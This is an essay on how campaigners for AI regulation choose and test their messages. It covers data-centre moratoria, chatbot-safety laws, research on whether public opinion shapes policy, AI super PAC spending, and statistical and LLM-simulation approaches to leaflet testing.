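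One bill would tie data centre construction to AI legislation. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop all new AI data centres "until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Companies that wanted to build would then have a reason to want an AI law. Sanders's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, describes the aim as ensuring "the safety of humanity". WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

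Support for a national data center moratorium grew after the election. Republican senator Josh Hawley also called for one, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), as did leading House Democrats, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). But a national pause could end with a law that addresses electricity prices and does not regulate AI models, which might satisfy the residents who started the campaign.

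### A march and a petition

PauseAI's march in London in February 2026, its biggest protest up to then, drew about 300 people. Around the same time, a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. Some advocates take the contrast as proof that warning about extinction is the wrong message.

The two numbers measure different things, because signing a petition takes a minute, while marching takes most of a Saturday and perhaps a train fare. If one signer in a hundred would march, the Pennsylvania petition represents 18 marchers. The residents were also trying to influence a particular decision, and local officials had the power to say no. PauseAI wants governments to agree to halt a global industry, and someone who fully accepts its warning could still doubt that marching through London would help.

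The campaigns also recruit differently. Opponents of a data centre can recruit by knocking on every door near the site, whereas people who fear extinction are scattered across the country. A fairer comparison would keep the place, request and effort the same, for example by holding two marches in similar cities with the same publicity but different slogans. Anyone who judges messages by raw totals would also have to account for the more than one hundred British parliamentarians who signed ControlAI's statement on extinction.

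### Children and chatbots

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his death the following August. In September 2025 Garcia and other bereaved parents testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Senator Josh Hawley. The companies began to change their products before any court had ruled on the merits. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI later stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

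In October 2025, with Garcia's support, California passed SB 243, a law on chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, known as companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be children that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. On the same day, the governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children away from any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said it might amount to a total ban for minors.

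SB 243 covers the most capable models only when a company puts one into a companion product. It doesn't address whether a model can evade its developer's control or help someone make a weapon, and it doesn't apply to models that companies use only internally. SB 53, a separate California law that the governor signed two weeks before SB 243, addresses some of those dangers. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines catastrophic risk partly as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

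SB 53, California's law on catastrophic AI risk, followed the failure of SB 1047 and a report from an expert group that the governor had convened. Its supporters did not win it by campaigning about children and chatbots. The legislature handled a law prompted by those concerns in the same few weeks, but largely as a separate matter. Public alarm about children may still have made legislators more willing to regulate AI of any kind, but we can't tell from these two laws alone.

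Hawley's record leaves the same uncertainty. He and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal have proposed a ban on AI companions for children and a federal programme to test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. The two senators had already proposed licences for advanced AI in 2023, a year before Garcia's lawsuit, so parents' stories may not have led them to the larger issue.

### Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent

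Supporters of starting with a narrow harm often point to Britain. Molly Russell, who was 14, killed herself in November 2017 after seeing a lot of material about suicide and self-harm on social media. Her father, Ian, told her story publicly in January 2019. In 2022 a coroner found that "the negative effects of online content" had contributed to her death, which raised questions about the platforms' design as well as users' behaviour. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. It covers far more than self-harm, including fraud, terrorism and child abuse. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

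This is evidence that a parent's story can help pass a very broad law, but weaker evidence that the story caused the law to be broad. The government had published a strategy on internet safety the month before Molly died, and children's charities had campaigned for years. While the bill was in Parliament, ministers also narrowed it by dropping duties about material that is legal but harmful to adults.

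The Act also expanded only to similar kinds of harm. People encounter self-harm posts, fraud and terrorist propaganda on online services, so the same duties could cover them all. Requiring tests of whether an unreleased model can design a pathogen would take a different kind of rule, for a different kind of company. Even ordinary chatbots fitted the Act awkwardly. Ofcom explained in 2024 that the Act covered some of them, such as those that search the web or let users share what they make, but one-to-one chatbots could fall outside it. In February 2026, after the Grok scandal, the government said it would close that gap.

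These campaigns can also be slow, which is a problem for people who expect dangerous AI soon. Nearly five years passed between Ian Russell's first interviews and the Act, and the main duties to protect children took effect only in July 2025.

### Does public pressure change policy at all?

The best-known reason for doubt is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), in which Gilens and Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that American pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. They checked whether the government adopted each change within four years and fitted an equation of this kind:

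adoption = b₀ + b₁ × average citizens' support + b₂ × affluent citizens' support + b₃ × interest groups' support + error

In an analysis of average citizens alone, policies with more support were more likely to be adopted, with a coefficient of 0.64. When the equation also included the affluent and interest groups, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Average citizens seemed to get what they wanted mainly when richer people wanted it too.

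Critics have pointed out how often income groups agree. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the same proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. When two groups agree so often, it is hard to tell statistically which one the government followed.

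The average across 1,779 proposals also hides differences between issues that get little public attention and those that get a lot. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared public opinion with state law on 39 policies. State law matched the majority view only about half the time, but more often on issues that received more attention. Lobbyists usually face little public opposition on issues like a detailed rule on model testing. If such a rule became as familiar to people as a nearby data centre, legislators would have more reason to fear voters.

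The ballot results can't settle this argument, because voters decide ballot measures themselves. Abbott's decision to halt permits is a better example of a politician responding, since he made it six weeks before an election. In an NBC exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That is much higher salience than the earlier surveys found, although the exit poll named the issue in its question.

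Attention to AI may not spread to every part of the subject. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about five million public Twitter messages about AI with messages from members of Congress between 2017 and 2021. He used statistical models that ask whether public discussion at one time helps to predict what politicians discuss later, beyond what their own earlier messages would predict. In a simplified form:

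Congress now = a + b × Congress earlier + c × public earlier + error

If *c* is clearly above zero, the public leads. Schiff found that the public led on AI in general but not on its ethical side, and that it had influence only when it discussed the economics of AI.

Both groups might have been reacting to the same news, with politicians a little slower, and posting a message on Twitter is very different from passing a law. The result still suggests an advantage for topics such as jobs and power bills. It also suggests that a conversation about jobs may not lead politicians to discuss the ethics of AI without further pressure.

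### Opponents have money and leaflets too

Companies can start from people's concerns as easily as campaigners can. In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, residents received flyers promising investment and well-paid careers if they approved Project Jupiter, a $165 billion data centre. Jobs were the theme that did best in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test.

The industry also spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on American campaigns if they don't coordinate with the candidates. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency and AI companies together spent $250 million. The side they backed lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the vote.

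The figures don't prove the money was useless, because they combine two industries and many of the candidates were Republicans in a bad year for Republicans. The groups' wins are also weak evidence that the money worked, since most came in seats that were safe from the start, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026).

The clearest warning to politicians came in the congressional primary of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote a state law requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans. The two main AI networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, whose figures Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. The networks are Leading the Future, which has backers from the AI industry, and Public First (not the London polling firm),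 which supports regulation.

Bores lost, and said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He may be right, but another legislator could look at the same race and decide not to introduce an AI bill. Bills that are never introduced for this reason won't appear in any count of wins and losses.

### When AI becomes a party issue

Public support is also less useful once the parties have taken opposite sides. For years, large majorities of Americans have favoured background checks on all gun sales, but Congress has not required them.

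At first, the two parties had similar concerns about AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports a survey of 129 state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022. Almost two-thirds wanted to start regulating AI rather than wait, with no clear difference between the parties, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern. But they differed over the remedy, with 67% of Democrats and only 38% of Republicans favoring formal government regulation. The sample included only about 43 Democrats, so a gap of less than about 18 points between the parties could easily be chance, but this gap was 29 points.

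Jacobson and colleagues also followed several bills from 2019 to 2022. In Idaho, supporters of a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first argued that the software could be racially biased. Opponents denied that there was a problem. The supporters then argued that the public should at least be able to see how the software worked. The bill passed unanimously, but only after they had removed the requirement to show that the software was free of bias.

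In Illinois, by contrast, both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, a block of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. In Colorado, a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote in 2021. A tougher bill on facial recognition won some Republican votes the next year, perhaps because six academics had testified for it.

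These few cases are all bills that passed, and all predate ChatGPT. They suggest that a campaign built on a familiar grievance also attracts that grievance's existing opponents. A campaigner who opens with racial bias will interest people who already care about racial justice but may lose legislators who vote against anything described in those terms. Few people object to transparency, but the Idaho law shows that it may do little for people worried about bias.

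Data centres have so far divided the parties less than most issues. Data Center Watch found that statewide moratorium proposals came from both parties, and Hawley and Blumenthal have a joint bill, the GRID Act, to stop data centres from raising household power bills. But Democrats campaigned hardest against the construction boom in 2026, and they won, which gives them a reason to claim the issue and Republicans a reason to either oppose their position or adopt it. The topic campaigners choose could affect how Republicans respond. Environmental harm did best in the Social Change Lab's British experiment, but American voters already associate environmental regulation with Democrats, while both parties promise lower bills. An American group that needs votes from both parties might therefore have to lead with electricity prices, even if water and climate would bring it more signatures.

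## How can an advocate write and test a message?

A small group can write a sound message in a few weeks if it picks one audience and one action, listens to that audience, and asks for something that would help. Testing the message is harder. A dozen interviews will reveal most common misunderstandings, but it takes about 2,500 people to show that one leaflet collects noticeably more signatures than another. Simulated audiences can help identify poor drafts, but they can't replace tests with real people.

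Suppose the group with the two leaflets, eleven volunteers in one British town, has narrowed its aim and now wants independent testing of AI products that children use. The events below are invented.

### Choosing an audience, an action and a worry

PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* lists "normal people" as an audience, alongside students, journalists, politicians and unions. A group of eleven volunteers needs a narrower audience. They choose parents at the town's three secondary schools, because they can meet parents at the gates, and ask them only to sign a petition to the local MP. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion increased action mainly among people who already supported a cause, so it makes sense to ask parents who are already uneasy.

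The volunteers then talk to fifteen parents without mentioning tests. They ask what, if anything, bothers the parents about their children and AI, and write down their exact words. They also use laddering, a technique Stone used to analyse his focus groups. The interviewer asks why something matters, then why that answer matters, until the person names something they care about deeply. One mother complains that her son talks to a chatbot until one in the morning. Asked why that matters, she says he used to talk to her. Asked why that matters, she says she might not know if something was wrong, a worry that a leaflet about sleep would not address.

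| What parents said | Parents (of 15) | Would independent testing help? |
|---|---|---|
| "He's on it till one in the morning" | 7 | A little. Testers could look for tricks that keep children talking, but they wouldn't limit the hours |
| "I don't know what it tells her when she's upset" | 5 | Yes. Testers could pose as an unhappy child and check the answers |
| "It does all his homework" | 4 | No |
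| "It knows everything about her" | 2 | Only if the tests covered what the company does with the data |

Testing would address the worry about upset children better than the most common worry, late-night use. *Affirmative Futures*, a MacArthur Foundation guide for campaigners on technology and justice, recommends making the problem match the solution. The group could open with upset children, or it could open with late nights and add limits on late-night use to its request. It shouldn't open with late nights and ask only for tests, because parents would be signing for something that barely touches their complaint. The volunteers choose the upset child. Fewer parents raised that worry, but with only fifteen parents, the gap between seven and five means very little.

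### Where the existing guides disagree

Before drafting, the volunteers read five guides. Three come from organisations that fear a catastrophe: PauseAI's guide, ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* and the Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks*. The other two, the MacArthur guide and the FrameWorks Institute's toolkit *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (August 2026), concentrate on present harms.

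| Guide | How to open | How to handle extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | With shared values, such as wanting technology to work as intended | Use plain words and start from real incidents |
| ControlAI | With something the person already cares about | Work up to it from near-term concerns |
| PauseAI | No fixed opening, but defer to experts | Say how worried you are |
| FrameWorks Institute | With an explanation of how AI works | Don't lead with AI as an unstoppable force |
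| MacArthur Foundation | With what people want and need | Avoid it |

The sharpest disagreement is over explanation. In its toolkit, FrameWorks Institute makes "Start with Explanation" its first principle and opens its sample message with a definition of AI. It also tells advocates to lead with the value of justice, and it is hard to lead with both. Stone gives nearly the opposite advice, to show people that someone credible is in control instead of trying to educate them out of their concerns. FrameWorks's experiments compared explanations with no message at all, so they support including an explanation but don't show that it should come first. The group decides to put one short explanation after the parent's worry.

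The guides also differ on emotion. PauseAI wants campaigners to show their worry and anger, while ControlAI wants them to appear calm and reasonable with sceptics. Both could be right, since a rally and a chat with a doubtful neighbour call for different approaches.

In its advice on which experts to quote, ControlAI suggests the heads of AI companies before independent scientists, but company heads failed to persuade American conservatives in Engagious's dial tests.

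The two camps even describe AI differently. PauseAI calls AI models "digital brains", while FrameWorks Institute warns against metaphors that imply AI thinks. PauseAI's phrase is closer to how many people already talk, but Stone suspects that comparing AI to a brain makes regulation feel less natural, because people are used to regulating machines. Neither he nor the guides report testing which description gets more people to act.

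All the guides that mention listening recommend it, but an advocate can stop listening by deciding beforehand what people really mean. Center for AI Safety suggests that worries about unemployment are often worries about losing control over one's life, which are easy to connect to the fear that AI will disempower humanity. Sometimes that will be true, but a man who is worried about losing his job may just be worried about the rent.

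FrameWorks based its toolkit on its own experiments. The other four guides draw on experience and judgement but cite no tests of their advice, so the group treats that advice as ideas to try.

### Which words worked with the British public?

Diffusion, Stone's organisation, ran dial tests of five short messages with people in its survey. The dial went from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral, and people gave a considered rating afterwards.

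| Message | Main request | Dial after ten seconds | Considered rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Make AI companies get consent and pay for creative work | 61.8 | 75.4 |
| Independent regulator | Legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems | 61.4 | 72.7 |
| Workers | Give workers and unions a seat at the table | 61.9 | 72.2 |
| Long-term risk | Keep AI under human control and build safeguards now | 53.9 | 70.4 |
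| Innovation and growth | Support innovation, with clear rules based on risk | 62.5 | 67.1 |

Stone concludes that the strongest messages name who is responsible, a concrete harm and a clear remedy. This advice is sensible, but Diffusion tested only one text on each theme, so the results don't show whether a message did well because of its structure or its subject. The copyright message may have done best because people feel strongly about copyright.

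During the regulator message, ratings rose by 11 to 18 points in all six of Stone's mindsets as the speaker proposed a specific power to test and switch off AI systems. This is the most useful result for a group that wants independent testing. Some of that rise may happen whenever a message turns from a problem to its solution, but it is encouraging that people with such different views of AI all warmed to the proposal.

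Diffusion's focus groups also revealed a problem that the scores had not shown. The workers message had a patriotic opening, and dial ratings rose 12 points in the first ten seconds. But five of the nine participants in two later groups rejected that opening. One said the message was written about people like her, not for them. An employment lawyer suggested dropping the flag and naming workers in call centres, hospitals, warehouses and classrooms.

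Diffusion also tested wording in the survey by asking three random groups how important it was for Britain to develop its own AI. With no rival mentioned, 53% said extremely or very important. This rose to 63% when the question added "rather than relying on technologies from the United States", but only to 55% when it added "before China does". The question was about building British AI, so the result doesn't show whether the American comparison would also raise support for safety tests.

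Other comparisons are weaker evidence. Independent regulators had a net favourability of +26, against −8 for Britain's AI Security Institute, and Stone advises campaigners to talk about an "independent watchdog". But these are different bodies, so the gap doesn't show how a change of name would affect favourability. Stone also presents some questions as A/B tests, though the same people answered them twice, before and after seeing other material. Net support for government powers to investigate and halt risky AI rose from 57 to 62 points. There was no comparison group, so answering the question twice could have caused the rise.

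Diffusion also asked people to explain AI to a friend. They most often compared it to a brain or body (23.8%) or to a machine (21.9%), and only 2.3% used the language of journeys, such as "a path forward". In a small collection of texts by politicians, officials, executives and other elites, the figure was 25%. The difference in task probably explains part of this gap, because people often explain what something is by comparing it to an object, while policy speeches often discuss the way ahead. Still, the group can leave out journey metaphors without losing anything.

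### A weak draft and a better one

One volunteer writes this:

> Chatbots harm thousands of young people every day. They run on language models, which write by predicting one small piece of text at a time, and developers can't guarantee that these models will behave as intended. The models need rigorous testing. We invite you to join the discussion.

After some argument, the group replaces it with this:

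> Your daughter is upset at one in the morning, and she tells a chatbot because it's always available. You may not know what it says back, and we don't either. The company that makes the chatbot chooses how to test it, and its tests can miss problems that appear only when children use it. We want a law requiring AI companies to let an independent watchdog test chatbots before offering them to children. You can sign here to ask our MP to support it. We are eleven volunteers from this town. Some of us also fear that much more powerful AI could one day threaten everyone's lives, and we want independent tests for that too, but this petition is only about products that children use.

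Stone (2024) argues in *International AI Narratives Research* that a message must make clear who is doing what, why and how. Otherwise, readers or an opponent will fill in the gaps. The weak draft presents AI itself as the culprit, so a parent could reasonably decide to take the phone away, while the better draft presents the culprit as a company that chooses its own tests.

The sentence about tokens is true but doesn't help anyone decide whether to sign. The sentence about tests missing problems does help, because without it a parent might think the company's own checks were enough. The weak draft also ends by inviting people to a conversation, which gives them nothing to do. The last paragraph of the better draft tells parents the group's wider aims before they sign, following the honesty test in the section on extinction.

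The group then finds a source for every factual claim. It can't support "thousands of young people every day", so it would have had to cut that line however well it tested. An early version of the better draft also wrongly claimed that no law protected children from chatbots. The Online Safety Act already covers some chatbots, and ministers have promised to extend it. One volunteer agrees to check the law again on the day the leaflet is printed.

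Facts borrowed from other groups need the same care, because they can go out of date. The Center for AI Safety, for example, tells advocates to reassure people that the US AI Safety Institute is testing major models, but the US government renamed that institute in June 2025.

### A dozen interviews, or a small survey

The cheapest test costs a few evenings. The volunteers show the leaflet to twelve parents who haven't seen it, take it back, and ask what the group wants and who would have to do it. If one reader in five would misunderstand a sentence, the chance that at least one of the twelve will do so is:

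1 − 0.8¹² = 0.93, or 93%

The chance that twelve interviews will reveal a misunderstanding falls to 46% if it affects only one reader in twenty. The interviews are therefore likely to find common problems but will often miss rare ones. They also can't show which of two leaflets will collect more signatures.

Interviews also show why a message fails, which a low score alone would not explain. In Engagious's sessions, the claim that AI makes people "dumber" did poorly because people who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber.

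An advocate can also ask the parent what they would tell a friend about the leaflet. The idea comes from Safe to Say's *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here's how*, which describes a service that screens messages about AI. In its example, a message about AI companies spending $175 million on elections becomes, after three retellings, a vague complaint about companies donating to campaigns. The service simulates the retelling, but real parents can do it just as easily.

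Three of the twelve parents think the group wants to ban chatbots, so the group adds, "Chatbots that pass could stay on sale." It avoids saying "We don't want to ban chatbots" because the MacArthur Foundation guide warns that people remember a phrase even when the speaker is denying it.

With a little more money, the group could survey 200 parents. A percentage from a random sample of that size has a margin of error of up to about 7 points, which is good enough to learn whether most readers understand who would do the testing. But parents who answer a link in a school newsletter aren't a random sample, and they probably care more than most.

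A survey of 100 people can detect a big change in opinion, but it can't show which of two decent drafts works better. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which an advocate showed short explainers to 100 people and found that the explainers raised concern about AI and support for regulating it. If researchers split 100 people between two explainers, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 points, so only a very large gap would stand out.

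### How many people does an experiment need?

To find out which leaflet gets more signatures, the group needs a randomised experiment. Suppose 25% of readers sign after the old leaflet, and the group wants to be able to detect a rise to 30%. The usual formula for the number of people who must read each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two signing rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at the usual 5%. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that the experiment would detect a real rise to 30% four times out of five. With these figures:

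n = 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.21) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,250

Two leaflets therefore need about 2,500 readers. The number depends heavily on the size of the difference:

| Signing rates to tell apart | People per leaflet |
|---|---|
| 25% and 35% | 325 |
| 25% and 30% | 1,250 |
| 25% and 27.5% | 4,850 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,800 |

An online panel is expensive for a group this small. The budget of Common Signals, a proposed research project on AI messages, works out to roughly $7 per person surveyed, so surveying 2,500 people would cost about $18,000.

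Handing out leaflets is cheaper, and it also tests whether people bother to read them. The group could give each version its own web address, print 3,800 copies of each, shuffle them into one pile, and hand them out in order. Otherwise, volunteers might give their favourite version to the people who look friendliest. Most people who take a leaflet won't sign anything, so the last row of the table is the realistic one here.

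If the experiment finds no clear difference, the group can use whichever version is shorter or more candid.

### Why the best of ten leaflets may be no better

If a group tests ten leaflets and keeps the one with the highest score, it may be choosing a leaflet that was only lucky. Suppose each leaflet would get 25% of readers to sign, and 200 people read each one. By chance alone, the best will typically score about 30% and the worst about 20%, so the winner would look five points better than average even though all ten are equally good.

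To check whether the apparent winner was only lucky, the group can test it again on new people against the leaflet it already uses, with 1,250 readers for each. If the winner really is better, it should do well again, but if it was only lucky, its score will probably fall towards 25%. Reusing the first readers wouldn't help, because any luck in their results is part of why the group picked that leaflet.

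Message tests rarely produce a clear winner, even with a lot of data. The news site Upworthy ran thousands of headline tests between 2013 and 2015. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) examined 1,695 of them in which every headline had appeared at least 3,000 times. After a correction for the number of comparisons, one headline clearly beat all its rivals in only 190 tests, or about one in nine.

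Maiorano also points out two ways testers can fool themselves. One is to see which headline is ahead and then test only whether that headline is better, which doubles the chance of a false winner from 5% to 10%. The other is to keep checking the results and stop when they look good, as Upworthy's editors sometimes did. The group should write down its main outcome, the sample size and the closing date before handing out any leaflets.

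### Can a language model stand in for the audience?

An advocate can ask a language model to react to a leaflet as a mother of two in Leeds might, and get an answer in seconds for almost nothing. There is good evidence that such simulations are informative. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, a study in *Nature* led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants. According to Bickley, an economist who wrote about the study, the model often ranked treatments well but estimated effects about twice as large as the real ones. Combining its predictions with human forecasts worked better than either alone.

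Those experiments recorded survey answers, and predicting what people do seems to be harder. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, showed models pairs of Upworthy headlines with clearly different click rates and asked which one readers had clicked more. Guessing would be right half the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model than GPT-4, was right 72.1% of the time, and a much simpler statistical method trained on past clicks did slightly better. A small language model was right 53.7% of the time before the researchers trained it on real clicks and 86.5% of the time afterward.

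The small model also favoured headlines that asked a question, although questions reduced clicks. The group's new leaflet opens with a question to parents. Leaflets may work differently from headlines, but the volunteers have good reason to test a version without the question rather than rely on a model to judge it.

More elaborate simulations aren't necessarily more accurate. Maiorano compared a panel of ten simulated people from different backgrounds with a single prompt telling the model to answer as a generic reader. With GPT-4.1, the panel picked the winning headline 42.0% of the time and the generic reader 61.7%. Another model showed the same pattern, although the panel did better in a rougher comparison using Reddit posts. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that adding more personal data improved predictions of how people would vote in the 2026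 midterms but worsened predictions of whether they approved of President Trump.

Simulations are especially risky for comparing groups. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026, for the Pew Research Center) found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. A campaigner who asked simulated mothers and fathers about chatbots might therefore design separate leaflets for them even though real mothers' and fathers' views barely differ.

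Simulations may also show effects where there are none. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses an attempt to reproduce 156 psychology and management studies with language models. The models matched up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Two competent leaflets will often perform about equally well, and a simulated audience may show a difference between them that doesn't exist.

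Hullman and colleagues think simulations can help researchers explore ideas before a study with people, and they describe a way to combine simulated and real answers. Researchers collect answers from some real people, measure how far the model's predictions for those people were wrong, and correct a larger set of predictions by that amount. If the model predicted that 38% of 300 real parents would sign and only 26% did, a prediction of 40% for a much larger group would come down to about 28%. This method still requires real parents, and it saves little money if the model's errors vary a lot from person to person.

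The group could reasonably ask a model to find confusing sentences, suggest objections and help cut twenty drafts to four. Safe to Say, which runs messages past 17 simulated audiences, calls its method a screening tool, not polling. The group shouldn't tell its MP that 70% of parents support the petition if no real parent has answered.

### Could campaigns share the cost?

Few small groups can afford to survey 2,500 people, and many of them want to know the same things. Common Signals proposes to do the research once and share it for free, following the example of Climate Outreach. It intends to serve both people who work on present harms and people who fear extinction. Its first study would test messages and messengers on about 2,000 American adults, grouped by their values, with a preregistered analysis plan. The study would take about six months and cost about $58,000, or $12,000 for a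 smaller version. The project's funding page shows no bids so far.

Common Signals' sample may be too small for its purpose. The project aims to find clear differences between segments, and would count finding none as a useful result. But if it randomly assigned 2,000 people to four messages and divided them into five segments, only about 100 people in each segment would see each message. If 25% of those people signed after one message, about 43% would have to sign after another for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding no differences would therefore be weak evidence that none exist. The project could detect smaller differences with the same number of people by showing each person several messages, or by testing only two.

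Campaigns could also pool the tests they already run. Each group could publish both versions of its leaflet, how many people received each and how many signed, even when there was no difference. Over time, this would build a collection like Upworthy's. Researchers could search it for patterns that no single campaign could detect. They could also train a model on what people actually did, which is what made the difference in Jung and An's headline tests.
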